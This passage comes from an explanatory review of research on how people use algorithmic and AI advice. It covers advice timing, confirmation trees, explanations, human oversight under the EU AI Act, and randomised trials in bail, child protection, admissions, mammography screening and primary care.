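The advice corrected 58 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. Final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the advice was shown from the start, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Delayed advice led to fewer mistakes than immediate advice when the AI was right (40 versus 56) but more when it was wrong (28 versus 21). Cognitive forcing is expected to have the opposite effect. In most of those 28 cases, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again. But the AI was wrong about only nine pairs of faces in the experiment, so a few unusual faces could have produced this pattern.

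In another experiment, 80 people could call up the AI's answer with a keypress. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and then followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its corrections, and overall accuracy didn't change. Someone who is confidently wrong won't ask for advice, which is a weakness of providing it only on demand.

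### Calling a second person only on disagreement

If people find it hard to give up an answer, the decision could go to someone who hasn't given one yet. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied such an arrangement, which they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
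3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's advice, and that answer decides it.

Let $p$ be the chance that each person is right and $a$ the chance that the AI is right. If all three make their errors independently, the tree's accuracy is

$$pa + p(1-a)p + (1-p)ap.$$

The terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the AI is wrong, and only the first person is wrong. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the total is $0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144$, or 92.8%. The first person and the AI disagree in 26% of cases, so the tree needs 26 extra human judgements per 100 cases.

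Real errors aren't independent, because a blurred scan is hard for everybody. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the tree on more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines and rearrest. They used it to combine the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided, and compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. The share of cases that needed the second person ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews.

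The gain comes from how the disagreements end. In 100 typical cases, the person and the AI disagreed about 34 times, and the AI was right in 21 of those. Berger and colleagues' averages imply these results:

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
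| A second person who hasn't seen it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI, every time | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who had already answered mostly stuck to their answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI twice as often when it was right. But across all cases where the AI is wrong, the tree does about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice. A clinic that fears a particular kind of AI mistake, such as a missed melanoma, might not accept that tradeoff.

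On these rounded averages, the tree does no better than letting the AI decide everything (the last row of the table), although the balance varied between datasets. Berger and colleagues therefore have a good case for using the tree rather than an AI adviser where somebody has decided that people must take part, but a weaker case for using it rather than full delegation.

Some of the tree's advantage may also come from having a second person, so a fairer comparison would let the advised person consult a colleague on hard cases. The tie-breaker's skill makes a large difference. For people in the weakest third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but did slightly worse than advice when the tie-breaker was weak. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read scans first and reserve its senior doctors for the disputed ones.

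The people in these datasets were not working in a tree. In a clinic, the second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care or guess which answer was the AI's. The first doctor might take less care, knowing that someone else would settle any dispute. Trials in which AI sorts mammograms for one or two radiologists come closer to testing this on real patients. Unlike learning to defer, the tree needs no record of how each expert performed on past cases, which is a practical advantage.

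### Warnings and recommendations

An algorithm can also give a warning instead of a recommendation. A hospital monitor, for example, might alert a doctor that a patient needs attention without recommending a treatment. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, of INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, compared the two kinds of help in chess, where computers play far better than people and the quality of every move is easy to measure. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, 36 of them with official master titles. In some games an AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others it flagged those moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

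Recommending a move and warning that a position was critical both helped players more than no help at all. Recommendations improved play most at the moment they appeared, but players took longer and made more mistakes on the moves that followed. Warnings improved play both at that moment and afterwards. For expert players, a warning gave over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation. Weaker players benefited less from warnings, presumably because a warning helps only players who can work out why the position is critical.

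Poulidis and colleagues think that the recommendations made players put in less effort. One participant, quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating. Another possible explanation is that players couldn't follow up the recommended moves. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) observes that the move a strong program rates best is best only if the player follows it up correctly. For example, a program might sacrifice a bishop for an attack that wins in six moves, but a player who can't find the other five loses the bishop and gains nothing. If this was the problem, the program should have recommended moves that players could follow up, because telling them to concentrate harder wouldn't have solved it.

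Many decisions have this structure. A doctor who starts a treatment on an AI's recommendation has to manage the complications, perhaps without further advice. However, the chess program's warnings were almost always worth heeding, so the experiment didn't test how well warnings work when many are false. Hospital staff, for example, have good reason to ignore an alarm that goes off all night for healthy patients.

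Highlighting falls between a warning and a recommendation, because it points to specific facts and leaves the conclusion to the person. Guo and Spiess consider this safer than a summary written by a language model, which might contain invented details. A highlighted fact is in the file, where the reader can check it. The algorithm can still mislead by what it leaves out, for instance if an employer's software highlights only the weak points of applicants it has been set up to reject. Guo and Spiess tested highlighting only in their housing simulation. In the nearest experiment with people, the AI's notes did little to protect Ohio State's nursing students from misleading predictions. Highlighting might work better if no prediction is shown with it.

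In a 2025 paper that Guo and Spiess also cite, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that telling people what information an algorithm uses makes them weight its advice less naively. Knowing what information the sepsis forecast used would have helped the nurse avoid double counting.

In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) worked with airline pilots on diversions, when a flight has to land somewhere other than its destination. His studies suggest that the AI should support the pilots' reasoning from the beginning and recommend an option only towards the end, if at all. This fits the experiments in which people judge a case before seeing the algorithm's advice, but his studies were qualitative and did not count good and bad diversions.

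### Showing how sure the algorithm is

A person who can't tell when an algorithm's advice is wrong might do better if shown how uncertain that advice is. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels for each. They answered alone and then again after seeing the AI's ranking of the labels. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each label.

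| | Plants | Animals | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI's ranking | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| With the ranking and probabilities | 53% | 63% | 57% |
| AI's first choice alone | 58% | 62% | 59% |

The probabilities helped people without making them significantly more confident. But participants as a whole would have done better by always accepting the AI's first choice, so the probabilities may have worked largely by making them accept it more often. People with probabilities beat the AI only on animals, which they said they knew more about, and only by one point. One would hope to see this from people who combine a forecast with their own knowledge, but a one-point difference could easily be chance.

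Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists give little reason to expect more from showing people probabilities.

### Why explanations often fail to help

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answers, so that the person can judge whether its reasons are good. But most systems explain their wrong answers as readily as their right ones, so the presence of an explanation is not evidence that the answer is right.

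Zhang found that explanations showing which features had influenced the AI reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. To check an explanation, people need to know roughly what the right answer looks like, and people who know that have little need for the AI. If an AI identifies a bird as a heron because of its long legs, a birdwatcher who recognizes a flamingo can reject the answer, but someone who knows neither bird can only confirm that the legs are long.

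Even an uninformative explanation can raise people's scores. Suppose it makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice they disagree with, whether or not the advice is right. In Berger and colleagues' 100 typical cases, people would gain 2.1 right answers from the 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and lose 1.3 from the 13 in which it was wrong. They would score slightly higher without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were usually wrong when they disagreed with it, the same explanation would lower their scores.

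This may be why results on explanations look inconsistent. In 16 experimental conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues separately estimated how willing people were to accept advice and how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. They found no clear overall change in either. The tree was still more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones. The AI was right 87% of the time on that task, so people would have done well simply to follow it.

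In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, either with or without an explanation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it transparent were, other things being equal, less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. But they also thought the AI was more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who thought this were more likely to abandon right answers. The experiment varied only the explanations, so the links between people's attitudes and their mistakes are correlations.

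Extra detail can be useless. In a third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants always saw the AI's verdict on the two faces and could ask for a similarity score, such as 58%, which gave them nothing to check. They asked in about 13% of cases, and in those cases they agreed with the AI less and did worse. The score may not have misled them, because they probably asked about pairs they already doubted, but it didn't settle those doubts correctly.

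### Human monitors and the duty to have them

Many organisations want the algorithm to do the work and a person to catch its mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, who predicted American pupils' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could take their predictions from a statistical model or from another person, which they knew were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the prediction unchanged, while others could adjust it.

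People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they couldn't adjust its prediction. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points, much as it had made participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' work more willing to use a model. But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to change the predictions with the largest errors, and they made smaller changes when they did.

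The monitors had little chance of doing better. They saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so they had no extra information with which to correct it, and they never learned how any prediction had turned out. A very large error probably meant that a pupil had done far better or worse than those facts suggested, in which case the facts would have made the recommendation look sensible. In their summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance will depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the monitor is and whether the monitor can make sense of the information behind the recommendation.

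The law increasingly relies on such monitors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. None of these requirements applies yet, because an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

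Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight that human oversight laws require, as the evidence on automation bias and poor overrides suggests. He also argues that promising a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use, while the official who signed off takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

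His demand for evidence seems right, and Sele and Chugunova's results support it. But they don't show that people should leave the decision to the algorithm. A monitor may have private information, as the emergency doctors with bleeding patients did. Even the volunteers matching faces kept their right answer in 84% of cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. A person can also answer for a decision in a way that software can't, and gives a defendant or patient someone to argue with. These reasons would hold even if the monitor never improved average accuracy, but they are much weaker if the monitor approves everything without reading it.

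Article 14 also doesn't specify how or when the overseer should see the algorithm's advice. An agency could ask officials for their own assessment first, or send disagreements to a second official, and still comply. It could also show officials a finished answer with a "confirm" button, though this arrangement has the least evidence supporting it.

### How far the results carry over

Having people judge before they see the advice has the widest support from experiments in which people actually worked that way. It limited the influence of wrong advice in judgements of guilt, food choices and skin diagnoses, and gave the best accuracy in pretrial predictions. The exception is face matching, where judging first reduced one kind of mistake but not the total number.

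The confirmation tree has beaten ordinary advice in more tasks than any other arrangement, but all ten results come from one team's reanalysis of old data. Only one experiment, in one game, supports using warnings over recommendations, and only a simulation supports highlighting. Probabilities helped in the plant and animal experiment but made no reliable difference across many others. Researchers have tested explanations more than any of these and found no consistent benefit.

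Sele and Chugunova's finding about the largest errors also comes from one experiment, in which the monitors had no information beyond the algorithm's inputs. The experiment would be worth repeating with monitors who can read the file, telephone the school and learn a year later whether they were right.

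## Randomised trials in courts, hospitals and public agencies

A randomised trial on real cases can show whether a defendant returned to court or a child was harmed, which experiments with volunteers or written cases can't. Officials decide a randomly chosen share of cases with the algorithm's advice and the rest without it. With enough cases, the people in the two groups are similar, so a clear difference in their outcomes is probably due to the advice.

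Such a trial measures the effect of *providing* the advice, including cases where officials ignore it, misread it or use it in a way its designers never intended. An agency considering a tool needs to know this effect, because buying the tool won't make its staff use it well.

### Bail in Dane County

In Dane County, court commissioners act as the judges at bail hearings. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they received the PSA in a random half of eligible hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of algorithmic risk scores with judges, although researchers had tested bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier.

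Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts show how often the judge set cash bail:

| PSA's recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The PSA changed who received cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. When the PSA was available, the judge rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail but only 11% of its recommendations for a signature bond.

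To find out whether the new decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work around the selective labels problem. They count cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment means that about the same share of defendants in each group would have behaved on a signature bond. Some of these defendants received one, and the court could see that they behaved. The others received cash bail needlessly. These two shares add up to about the same total in both groups, so if the share seen to behave on a signature bond is smaller in one group, the share given cash bail needlessly must be larger by about the same amount.

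For example, suppose that out of 1,000 defendants whose judge doesn't have the PSA, 600 receive a signature bond and commit no crime, and 150 receive one and commit a crime. With the PSA, the figures are 605 and 135. The judge has made 15 fewer errors of leniency and 5 fewer errors of harshness. We know the difference in harsh errors between the groups even though nobody knows how many defendants in either group received cash bail needlessly.

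In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Their method assumes that the PSA can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could also see the PSA, so a lawyer might have warned a client about a bad score. That would violate the assumption, though it seems unlikely to have happened often enough to matter.

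### The score without the judge

The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, so its performance must be inferred from cases in which its recommendation differed from the judge's decision. There were 284 such cases among those the judge decided without the PSA. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail, so the outcome on a signature bond was observed. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, so the outcome on a signature bond is unknown.

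About 5% of all defendants in the data committed a new violent crime. If that was also true of the 195, the judge was wrong about roughly 10 of them and the PSA would have been wrong about 185. The assumption most favourable to the PSA in the other 89 cases is that none of those defendants would have committed a new violent crime. The judge's errors would then rise to about 99, still far fewer than 185. Even if violent crime was three times as common among the 195, the PSA would have made more errors than the judge.

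Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such best and worst cases formally. They found that the PSA alone would have set too much cash bail, particularly for non-white defendants. They also tried Llama 3, a language model, in the judge's place, and it had the same fault. They gave it only the facts that go into the PSA, so its result is weak evidence of how a model with the whole case file would perform.

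The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the judge is clearly better than the PSA if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. Many people would put the figure lower, in which case it is unclear from the data which is better. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The PSA alone was never clearly better at any weighting from 0.01 to 100.

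### Why better information might not have helped

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. Cash bail of $500 or less replaced most of those signature bonds. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also didn't differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

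Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that cash bail rarely changes how defendants behave. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

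If this estimate is right, even a perfect forecast could have prevented misconduct by at most 5% of defendants. The PSA changed the decision for about 13 in every 100 defendants with a score of 5, so if 5% of those 13 could have been deterred, it would have prevented misconduct by fewer than one in 100. The estimate also raises a problem with how Ben-Michael and colleagues define an error. They treat cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, but it achieves little if that person would misbehave on cash bail too. They acknowledge that a fuller definition would consider how the person would behave under either decision, but this would require stronger assumptions.

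*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The county's Community Justice Council heard the final trial results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. The county had therefore used the tool in all eligible cases for four years without knowing whether it helped. The tool turned out to do no detectable harm, but the county did not know that when it ended randomisation.

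One county's experience with one simple score can't show that such tools never help courts. But in their wider review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Child protection

When somebody reports a concern about a child, a child-protection agency has to decide whether to investigate. A missed case can end in serious injury, and a needless investigation frightens a family and takes staff away from other children.

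Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether the workers making this decision had an algorithm's support. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, teams saw a score from 1 to 20 while they discussed a report. A score of 20 meant the child was in the 5% with the highest predicted risk of being taken from home within two years. The model was trained on several years of the agency's records.

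In a trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills found that hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the tool. The benefits were greatest for disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated and monitored Black children less.

In an early analysis of the trial, workers with the tool were less likely than workers without it to investigate families with a high predicted risk, and more likely to investigate families with a low one. This is the opposite of what one would expect if they had treated the score as a recommendation, so they apparently used it for something else.

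Grimon and Mills' explanation is that the tool helped workers examine the information that complemented it. Suppose a neighbour reports a filthy kitchen in a family with a long history at the agency, and a nurse reports an odd bruise on a baby whose family has none. Without the score, a team might spend most of its meeting on the first family's records. The score summarises those records, so the team can spend that time on the bruise instead. Workers also had good reason not to follow the score mechanically, because it predicted removal from home, and a child can be in danger of injury without being likely to be removed.

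If this explanation is right, the agreement rate would have been a poor measure of the tool's value, because children were safer even though workers departed from the score. The explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the trial randomised access to the tool and not how workers spent their meetings.

The size of the fall is uncertain too, since injuries that put a child in hospital are rare. If one child in fifty would otherwise have been admitted, a 29% reduction among half of the sample would amount to about 14 children. The AEA RCT Registry entry lists many hospital outcomes, including emergency visits, urgent admissions, injuries and vaccinations, and with so many, one can easily appear to improve by chance. But the researchers added this list in September 2022, when they had only just obtained the codebooks for the hospital records, so they hadn't simply picked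 injuries out of finished results.

A second trial gives some support. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports on 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. In this trial, staff decisions did shift toward the score. Children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

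Fewer reports don't necessarily mean less harm. Some of the fall could follow directly from the extra foster placements, because those children no longer live with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported. Removing a child who would have been safe at home is also a serious harm. Hospital admissions for injuries, as in Grimon and Mills's trial, are a better measure of harm because they depend less on whether someone calls the agency.

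### College admissions

None of these trials could ethically give officials worse advice on purpose. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found a way to vary the advice without doing so. They built two models for a highly selective American university, using the same method but slightly different years of past applications. The models were about equally accurate at predicting whom the university would admit, yet they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

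For each of 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally good models, chosen at random, with no indication that the other model might have given a different score. If the officers had relied heavily on the score, an applicant's prospects would have depended partly on that random choice. The "uncertainty" in the title refers to disagreement between the models' scores.

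Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the probability of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger disagreements didn't produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

The evidence for this is weaker than the sample size suggests. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points raises their chances by roughly a tenth. The data can rule out an effect larger than about one point, but even that would raise their chances by a quarter, which would certainly matter to an applicant. The two scores also differed by just one step for 45% of these applicants, so officers often had little to react to.

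Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have mostly ignored the score, or may have used it but sensibly treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Either explanation is plausible, because the university had introduced the score to help officers decide which applications to read first, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. The trial can't show whether the score improved admissions, because there is no agreed standard for who deserves a place and the models predicted only what the university had done before.

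The stakes are also different in a bail hearing or a hospital. A rejected applicant can usually go to another university, whereas an untreated cancer or a week in jail may do lasting damage. A tired doctor who sees a red warning on the screen might be more influenced by it than these officers were.

### Breast-cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The radiologist Kristina Lång and colleagues tested whether AI could decide which scans needed both of them. Their trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to the usual double reading or to a new procedure:

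1. An AI system called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads scans that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. Radiologists can see the score, and on the higher-scoring scans the AI also marks suspicious areas.

Radiologists did about 44% fewer readings under the new procedure. That would be a bad bargain if they missed more cancers, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

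| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to check that the new procedure wasn't much worse, and the results make an increase of more than about 18% in interval cancers unlikely. The extra cancers found at screening are much less likely to be due to chance.

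Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, so most of the other 65 would probably have come to light later or never. Of the 76, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread from where they began in the breast, and some such cancers never become dangerous. If the AI mainly found dangerous cancers early, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced ones, but it will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

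These results look better than those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions. But the Swedish AI also assigned a second radiologist to the scans most likely to need one. The trial changed the number of readers and gave them the AI's scores and marks at the same time. A third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help, would have made it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

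How much work the AI saves also depends on the country. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. MASAI tested one company's AI in one part of Sweden, and a different system, or less experienced Swedish radiologists, might do worse.

### A language model in working clinics

Good evidence from real patients is scarcer for language models. One of the larger studies is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and at OpenAI. Their tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. It was meant to interrupt only when something looked wrong, and the clinician made every decision.

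The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. This result is encouraging, especially because doctors with GPT-4 gained so little in Goh and colleagues' first trial. The Nairobi tool read clinicians' notes automatically, so they didn't have to think of the right question. It also resembled the warnings given to chess players, which helped them more lastingly than recommended moves did.

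But the reviewers judged written records, and a tool that reads notes encourages clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent drop in errors may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. The company that supplied the model also helped run the study, so an independent trial that follows patients' health would be much more convincing.

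### Advice, attention and defaults

Outcomes improved most clearly where the algorithm changed what people paid attention to. In MASAI, it directed the second radiologist to the riskiest scans, and in Grimon and Mills's trial, it seems to have freed workers to examine the report more closely. Advice in the ordinary sense came closest to succeeding in Northampton County, where supervisors gave more help to the children flagged by the score.

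Lee and colleagues mention a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University that fits this pattern. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information the algorithm didn't have. An algorithm can be useful by drawing attention to a student, even if it can't identify what the student needs.

MASAI is the only one of these trials that changed a default. Before, a second radiologist read every scan, but in the trial a second radiologist read only the scans that the AI scored as high risk. This change saved work, but it is also dangerous because if the AI gives a low score to a scan with a cancer that is hard to see, only one radiologist has a chance to find it.

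The trials also differ in how much the decision could achieve. An investigation can protect a child and a biopsy can find a tumour, but cash bail in Dane County seems to have changed the behaviour of very few people. Before it spends money on predictions, an agency could check how much its decisions can change outcomes, because a better algorithm won't help much if acting on a perfect forecast would barely help.

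The trials are few and differ in almost every respect, so these patterns only suggest causes. Trial results can also become outdated. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later, when hospitals could already buy newer software that the trial hadn't tested. A new version may be more accurate overall but miss a kind of tumour that the old one caught. A hospital that updates its system could keep a small random share of scans on the old procedure to get some evidence about the new version.

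## Records of systems in everyday use

Few of the courts and hospitals that use algorithms have tested them in a trial, but most keep records. These records cover far more decisions than a trial does, often over many years, and show how people behave when they aren't taking part in a study.

The drawback of these records is that nobody assigned the advice or the overrides at random. Judges tend to override in unusual cases, so researchers can learn little about whether overriding was wise by comparing overrides with other decisions. They therefore look for differences that are close to random, such as which judge was on duty, whether a score fell just above or just below a cut-off, or which families got the wrong score because of a software fault.

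### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels are a bigger obstacle in records than in trials. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on file. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 of those miss their court date. If the judge chose the other 20 roughly at random, about 2 of them would also have missed court, and the true rate for the whole group is about 10%. If the judge instead jailed those 20 after hearing that they planned to leave the state, and 10 of them would have missed court, the true rate is 18%.

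The file is the same in both cases. A model trained on the 80 released defendants will predict a 10% chance of missing court for everyone and may recommend releasing them all, which would add 2 missed court dates in the first case and 10 in the second.

As in Dane County, though, the problem affects only the people whom the judge jailed. If a model would have jailed someone whom the judge released, the record shows what that person did after release.

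### Bail in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this asymmetry. They had records on 758,027 defendants who faced a bail decision in New York City after arrests between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict this from their current charge, criminal history and age. The judges already had a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the study compares the model with people who had a simple aid.

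The model predicted that 62.6% of the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest would miss court. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have been willing to detain defendants only when the risk was very high.

Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared lenient judges with strict ones to test whether strict judges merely jail people at a lower level of risk. If so, strict judges should jail the same people as lenient judges, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judges release.

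They don't. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 66 more people per 1,000. All 66 could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about 22 did. The rest came from throughout the range of risk. The model would have chosen better:

| Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges | Extra people jailed per 1,000 | Fall in missed court dates |
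|---|---|---|
| What the next fifth of judges achieved | 66 | 9.9% |
| Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk | 66 | 20.1% |
| Jailing just enough to match the judges | 28 | 9.9% |

The outcomes needed for this comparison are known, because the model only jails people whom the lenient judges had released. But the comparison would overstate the model's performance if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting reliable people among those who look risky on paper, because part of the result would be due to the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence that the lenient judges were not unusually good at this.

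The researchers' most quoted figures are less certain. They estimate that if the model made every decision, the city could have about 25% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or jail about 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's behaviour from that of released defendants with similar records. They report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have known. The figures also describe a model that replaces the judge. In the Dane County trial, where a judge received only a score, outcomes didn't detectably improve.

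Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict what the judges would decide. Releasing defendants in the order this model predicted led to better outcomes than the judges' real decisions. The model lacks the judges' private information, but it also leaves out their bad moods and their reactions to a defendant's appearance, which seem to have harmed their decisions more than the private information helped.

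### Aims other than the predicted outcome

Judges may want something other than what the model predicts, an objection researchers call the *omitted payoff* problem. For example, a judge who cares most about violence might knowingly release someone who is harmless but likely to miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law narrows judges' aims, and they tested the most likely other aims. They found that their model's decisions would also have reduced arrests for violent crime, and that an adjusted version would have reduced racial disparities in jail.

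Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used the same New York data but assumed less about what judges want. His conclusions are much more modest than the headline figures suggest, and probably safer. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Handing over to an algorithm only the decisions where such mistakes occur would be an improvement, but handing over every decision might not be, depending on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

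The strongest evidence that judges have other aims comes from sentencing in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using a risk score to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. The two groups were nearly identical, but only people below the cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. People in that group were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

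The judges responded to the score, but only partly. They diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones. The overall incarceration rate stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, relative to older defendants, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences rose by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been about 15 points and 53%.

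A judge who gives a risky 19-year-old a lenient sentence may know the risk but think that a teenager deserves another chance. Someone who looked only at reoffending would count that sentence as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same leniency toward young defendants affects bail decisions, in which case Kleinberg and colleagues have overestimated how often judges mispredict.

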